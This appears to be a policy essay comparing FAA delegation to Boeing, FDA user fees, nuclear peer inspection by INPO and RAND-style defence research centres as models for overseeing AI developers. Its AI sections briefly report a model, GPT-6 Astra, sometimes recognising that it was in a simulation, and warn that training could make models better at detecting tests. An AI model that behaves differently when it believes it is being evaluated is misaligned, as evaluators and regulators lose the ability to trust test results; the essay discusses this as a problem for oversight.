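#### Taking the work back and returning it

In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA a say in who serves as a representative, and penalises managers who interfere with representatives' work. An inquiry under Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, found that even after the crashes Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The FAA was using those tests to help decide whether the MAX could fly again.

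Four years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General still judged oversight of Boeing's factories ineffective. Its report, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), made 16 recommendations and described continuing difficulty with allegations of undue pressure. One recommendation was that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before regaining delegated powers. The FAA agreed to do so by the end of September 2025, according to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

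The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, the last check on each finished aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks for some aircraft. Over eight months, the FAA (2026) found comparable production quality whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates, and it gave the work back to Boeing from 20 July 2026.

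This was a sensible way to test whether a company can check itself, though the FAA's announcement gave no figures, and Boeing presumably knew which weeks it was doing the checks and which weeks the FAA was. The comparison also covers only how well Boeing builds an aircraft, so it would not have detected a design flaw like the one in the 737 MAX's original MCAS software.

The FAA now does more of the certification work on new designs itself. When it certified the MAX 7 in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilot alerts (FAA, 2026). In October it certified the MAX 10, the first airliner approved under the full requirements of the 2020 act, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). Airlines have until October 2029, more than a decade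 after the first crash, to fit older MAX aircraft with protection against false sensor readings (AVweb, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

FAA head Bryan Bedford wants to leave more of the final checks to Boeing and place inspectors deeper inside its factories, according to Airways. Those inspectors would resemble the evaluators embedded in AI developers.

### Drug companies that pay for their reviews

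Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines. A full application cost about $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. It cannot turn to a more lenient agency, because only the FDA can approve drugs for the American market.

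The FDA accepts review deadlines in return for fees from drug companies. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard review to 10 months and kept a six-month limit for priority drugs. The FDA negotiates these deadlines with the industry every five years before Congress renews the law, so companies influence how long reviewers get. Critics complained that the fees made the agency too dependent on the companies, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

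KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The fees paid for hundreds of extra staff. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that review speed depended on the number of FDA staff, regardless of who funded them. Ordinary public money might therefore have bought the same speed without making the FDA dependent on company fees.

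#### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008 Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied how the deadlines had affected drug safety. Using the approval times of new drugs reviewed since 1950, they identified those the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline. Of 97 such drugs approved since 1993, 14% later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others, according to the trade magazine MM+M.

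One explanation is that reviewers close to a deadline approve drugs they would otherwise have studied for longer. They could also meet the deadline by refusing a drug, but they would have to defend the refusal to a company that has spent years on the product. Another explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so are approved close to the deadline. That would not explain why drugs approved after the deadline did better, since they should be at least as difficult.

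The percentages correspond to about 14 drugs in one group and six or seven in the other, so a few errors could change the result considerably. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's records did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and stood by their finding. In 2012 Carpenter and another group of colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

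Even if the deadlines did harm, faster approval also helps patients who are waiting. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than 56,000 years, which would make the benefit at least two and a half times the harm. But they counted harm only from withdrawn drugs, and a drug that injures people can stay on sale with a stronger warning.

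Carpenter and his co-authors argued for "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times. They expected this to keep reviews just as efficient without the risk that deadlines added. The fees and the deadlines came in the same law, but a government could adopt one without the other.

### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and enforce its own standards. That December, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund through membership dues.

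Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies' plants spends about two weeks at each site. They watch operators at work, inspect equipment and interview staff. An engineer who runs a similar reactor elsewhere will notice shortcuts that a government inspector with a checklist might miss. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO does not publish the ratings, but it shows every plant's score to the chief executives of all its members at an annual meeting, which the political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The embarrassment of a poor score is a strong incentive because the other executives have a reason to care about it. Three Mile Island had shown that one company's accident could turn the public and the government against them all.

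Reactor owners also have a financial stake in each other's safety. Under federal law, they all have to contribute if an accident at any U.S. plant costs more than that plant's liability insurance covers. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. So although the companies it inspects fund INPO, a plant cannot easily leave after a bad report, and there is no more lenient inspector to hire instead.

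#### The regulator behind INPO

Rees concluded that INPO's authority depended on the power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, to close plants, which INPO cannot do itself. His main example is Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, whose management INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top two executives soon left.

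Confidentiality helps INPO because staff speak more freely if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. It also prevents people who live beside a plant from finding out how its peers rate it. A campaign group sued for INPO reports that the NRC held, and lost in 1992. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the government may withhold information a company gives it voluntarily if the company would not normally make it public. Developers who hand test results to a government laboratory could try to rely on the same rule.

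#### Did the plants get safer?

American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration, and emergency shutdowns became far less common. Reliable plants are usually well managed, but output is not a direct measure of safety.

It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no plants without peer inspection to compare against. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the electricity business changed. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the consolidation of plants under fewer owners had raised performance by about 10%.

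Both layers of inspection can also miss the same danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had the power to close the plant, but its inspector general found that the agency had let the plant postpone an inspection, largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

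### Advisers that the Pentagon pays

RAND began in 1946 as a project inside Douglas Aircraft, which advised the US Army Air Forces on future weapons while competing to build them. Other manufacturers had little reason to trust its advice, so RAND became a separate non-profit in 1948, with help from the Ford Foundation. It now runs several federally funded research and development centres, which are private organisations that each have a government sponsor paying for most of their work.

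Federal procurement rules give such a centre unusual access to government and company data, including trade secrets. In exchange, it has to act in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. It may not use its access to compete with private firms. An agreement lasts up to five years, and before renewing the agreement, the sponsor has to review whether it still needs the centre.

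A long agreement lets researchers give unwelcome advice without immediately losing their contract. The ban on competing makes companies more willing to share secrets. Neither rule protects a centre from its sponsor, which chooses most of the questions and decides on renewal. A centre also cannot stop a product, because it only gives advice and the decision belongs to the Pentagon or Congress.

#### When objectivity held

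In the early 1950s the Air Force planned to rely on bomber bases overseas. A RAND team led by Albert Wohlstetter concluded that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of the bombers there. The officers who had made the plan did not welcome this conclusion, but RAND kept briefing them until the Air Force changed the plan.

In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin asked RAND how the armed forces could end their ban on gay personnel. RAND concluded that they could treat sexual orientation as irrelevant to military service, an approach many senior officers opposed. The government instead adopted "don't ask, don't tell", which still excluded people who served openly. RAND published its study anyway, and others could cite it in the years before Congress voted to repeal the policy in 2010.

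#### When it failed

RAND did worse in Vietnam. Its first interviews with prisoners and defectors, in 1964, suggested that the Viet Cong were committed and hard to defeat. Leon Gouré then took over the project and reported that bombing was breaking their morale. The Air Force, which was doing much of the bombing and paying for the research, liked his findings and helped spread them in Washington. Colleagues who read the same interviews disagreed with him, and RAND eventually replaced him. Mai Elliott tells this story in *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010), which RAND published.

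Commercial conflicts of interest have also occurred despite rules against them. In 2006 Dennis Blair, the president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, sat on the board of a company that supplied parts for the F-22 fighter while his institute was assessing a plan to buy more F-22s. The Pentagon's inspector general found that he had broken the institute's conflict-of-interest rules but not influenced the study. Blair resigned, but readers already had reason to doubt the study.

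### The four arrangements side by side

| | Aviation | Medicines | Nuclear power | Defence research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Boeing employees, under FAA supervision | FDA staff | INPO staff and peers from other plants, alongside the NRC's inspectors | Non-profit centres |
| Who pays | Boeing pays its representatives | Drug companies, through compulsory fees, and taxpayers | Plant operators pay INPO's dues | The sponsoring agency |
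| Who can stop a product | The FAA | The FDA | The NRC can close a plant. INPO cannot | The Pentagon or Congress |
| What the evidence shows | The FAA approved software that it did not understand | Much shorter reviews | Far more reliable plants | Some advice that sponsors disliked, and some that pleased them too much |
| What is disputed | Whether delegation or weak supervision was at fault | Whether deadlines let unsafe drugs through | How much of the improvement was due to INPO | Whether a centre can be independent of its sponsor |

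### How much of this applies to AI?

Peer inspection suits an industry with many similar companies that do not compete much. When INPO started, dozens of companies ran nuclear plants, and most sold electricity in territories where they had no rivals. An engineer from Ohio could inspect a reactor in Georgia without learning anything that would win customers. The few frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, so an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see the information OpenAI most wants.

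AI developers may also have less reason than reactor owners to protect each other's reputations. A nuclear accident made people afraid of every reactor, but an AI developer might gain customers if a rival has an accident. This would change if lawmakers made developers share the cost of a catastrophe, as reactor owners do. Insurers would find AI premiums harder to set, though, because they have few past accidents from which to estimate losses.

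The defence centres offer a better way to protect secrets than barring an evaluator at one developer from working at another. A research centre that can never sell a model, and whose staff face strict conflict-of-interest rules, could compare several developers more safely. METR resembles such a centre in some ways, but it has no five-year agreement with a sponsor and no legal right to anyone's data.

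The FDA's fee model is harder to apply to AI testing than it looks. Hundreds of companies pay fees to the FDA, so its budget doesn't depend much on any one of them. If six developers paid equal shares of an AI testing body's budget, each would provide about 17% of it, and the six would have strong bargaining power whenever the body's deadlines came up for renewal.

#### Speed

Boeing applied for approval of the first MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. Although the process took almost five years, the paperwork fell behind changes to one piece of software. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra about three months after GPT-5.6. A 10-month review like the FDA's would have taken longer than either model spent as the company's best.

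Certification rules also let Boeing treat the MAX as a modified version of an aircraft first approved in 1967. Boeing had to assess the changed parts and the areas they affected, but not every interaction across the whole aircraft. The international reviewers considered this inadequate for complex systems. A developer that tests only what it has changed in a model could make the same mistake. For example, training that improves a model at long tasks might also make it better at detecting that it is being tested.

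#### Measuring safety

Drug companies run trials that compare patients who take a medicine with patients who don't, nuclear operators record emergency shutdowns, and aviation authorities know how many flights end in a crash. AI has no agreed measure of this kind. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also behave differently because it has recognised a test, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised that it was in a simulation.

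American airlines had a single passenger death between 2010 and 2018, and the House committee thought this record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent. The record came from flying older designs, so it could not show that MCAS was safe. Similarly, a developer whose earlier models have caused no disaster has only weak evidence that a more capable one is safe.

#### Military value

AI is much closer to the weapons and strategies that RAND studies than to drugs, airliners or power stations. The FDA's reviewers do not work for a department that wants to use a new drug against an enemy. Airliners and power stations matter to national security, but the government does not usually need the newest one before a rival country gets it. Gouré's work is a warning for testers whose government is also an impatient customer. The Air Force did not have to order a favourable finding, because it could give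 more attention and money to the researcher who produced one.

#### A regulator that can say no

Regulators in other industries can stop unsafe products and operations. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, and the FDA can refuse to approve a drug. The European Commission has a comparable power over AI models in its market, but no US safety agency has a standing power to stop an unsafe model. The auditors promised under the Accord will report to the developers' own boards. The owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant ignored similar criticism for years, until the NRC closed the plant.

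When the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, it did not measure them against a published safety standard. A nuclear operator knows that fixing what INPO finds makes trouble with the NRC less likely. An AI developer has no such assurance, so the threat of a shutdown gives it more reason to stay on good terms with the White House than to satisfy its auditor.
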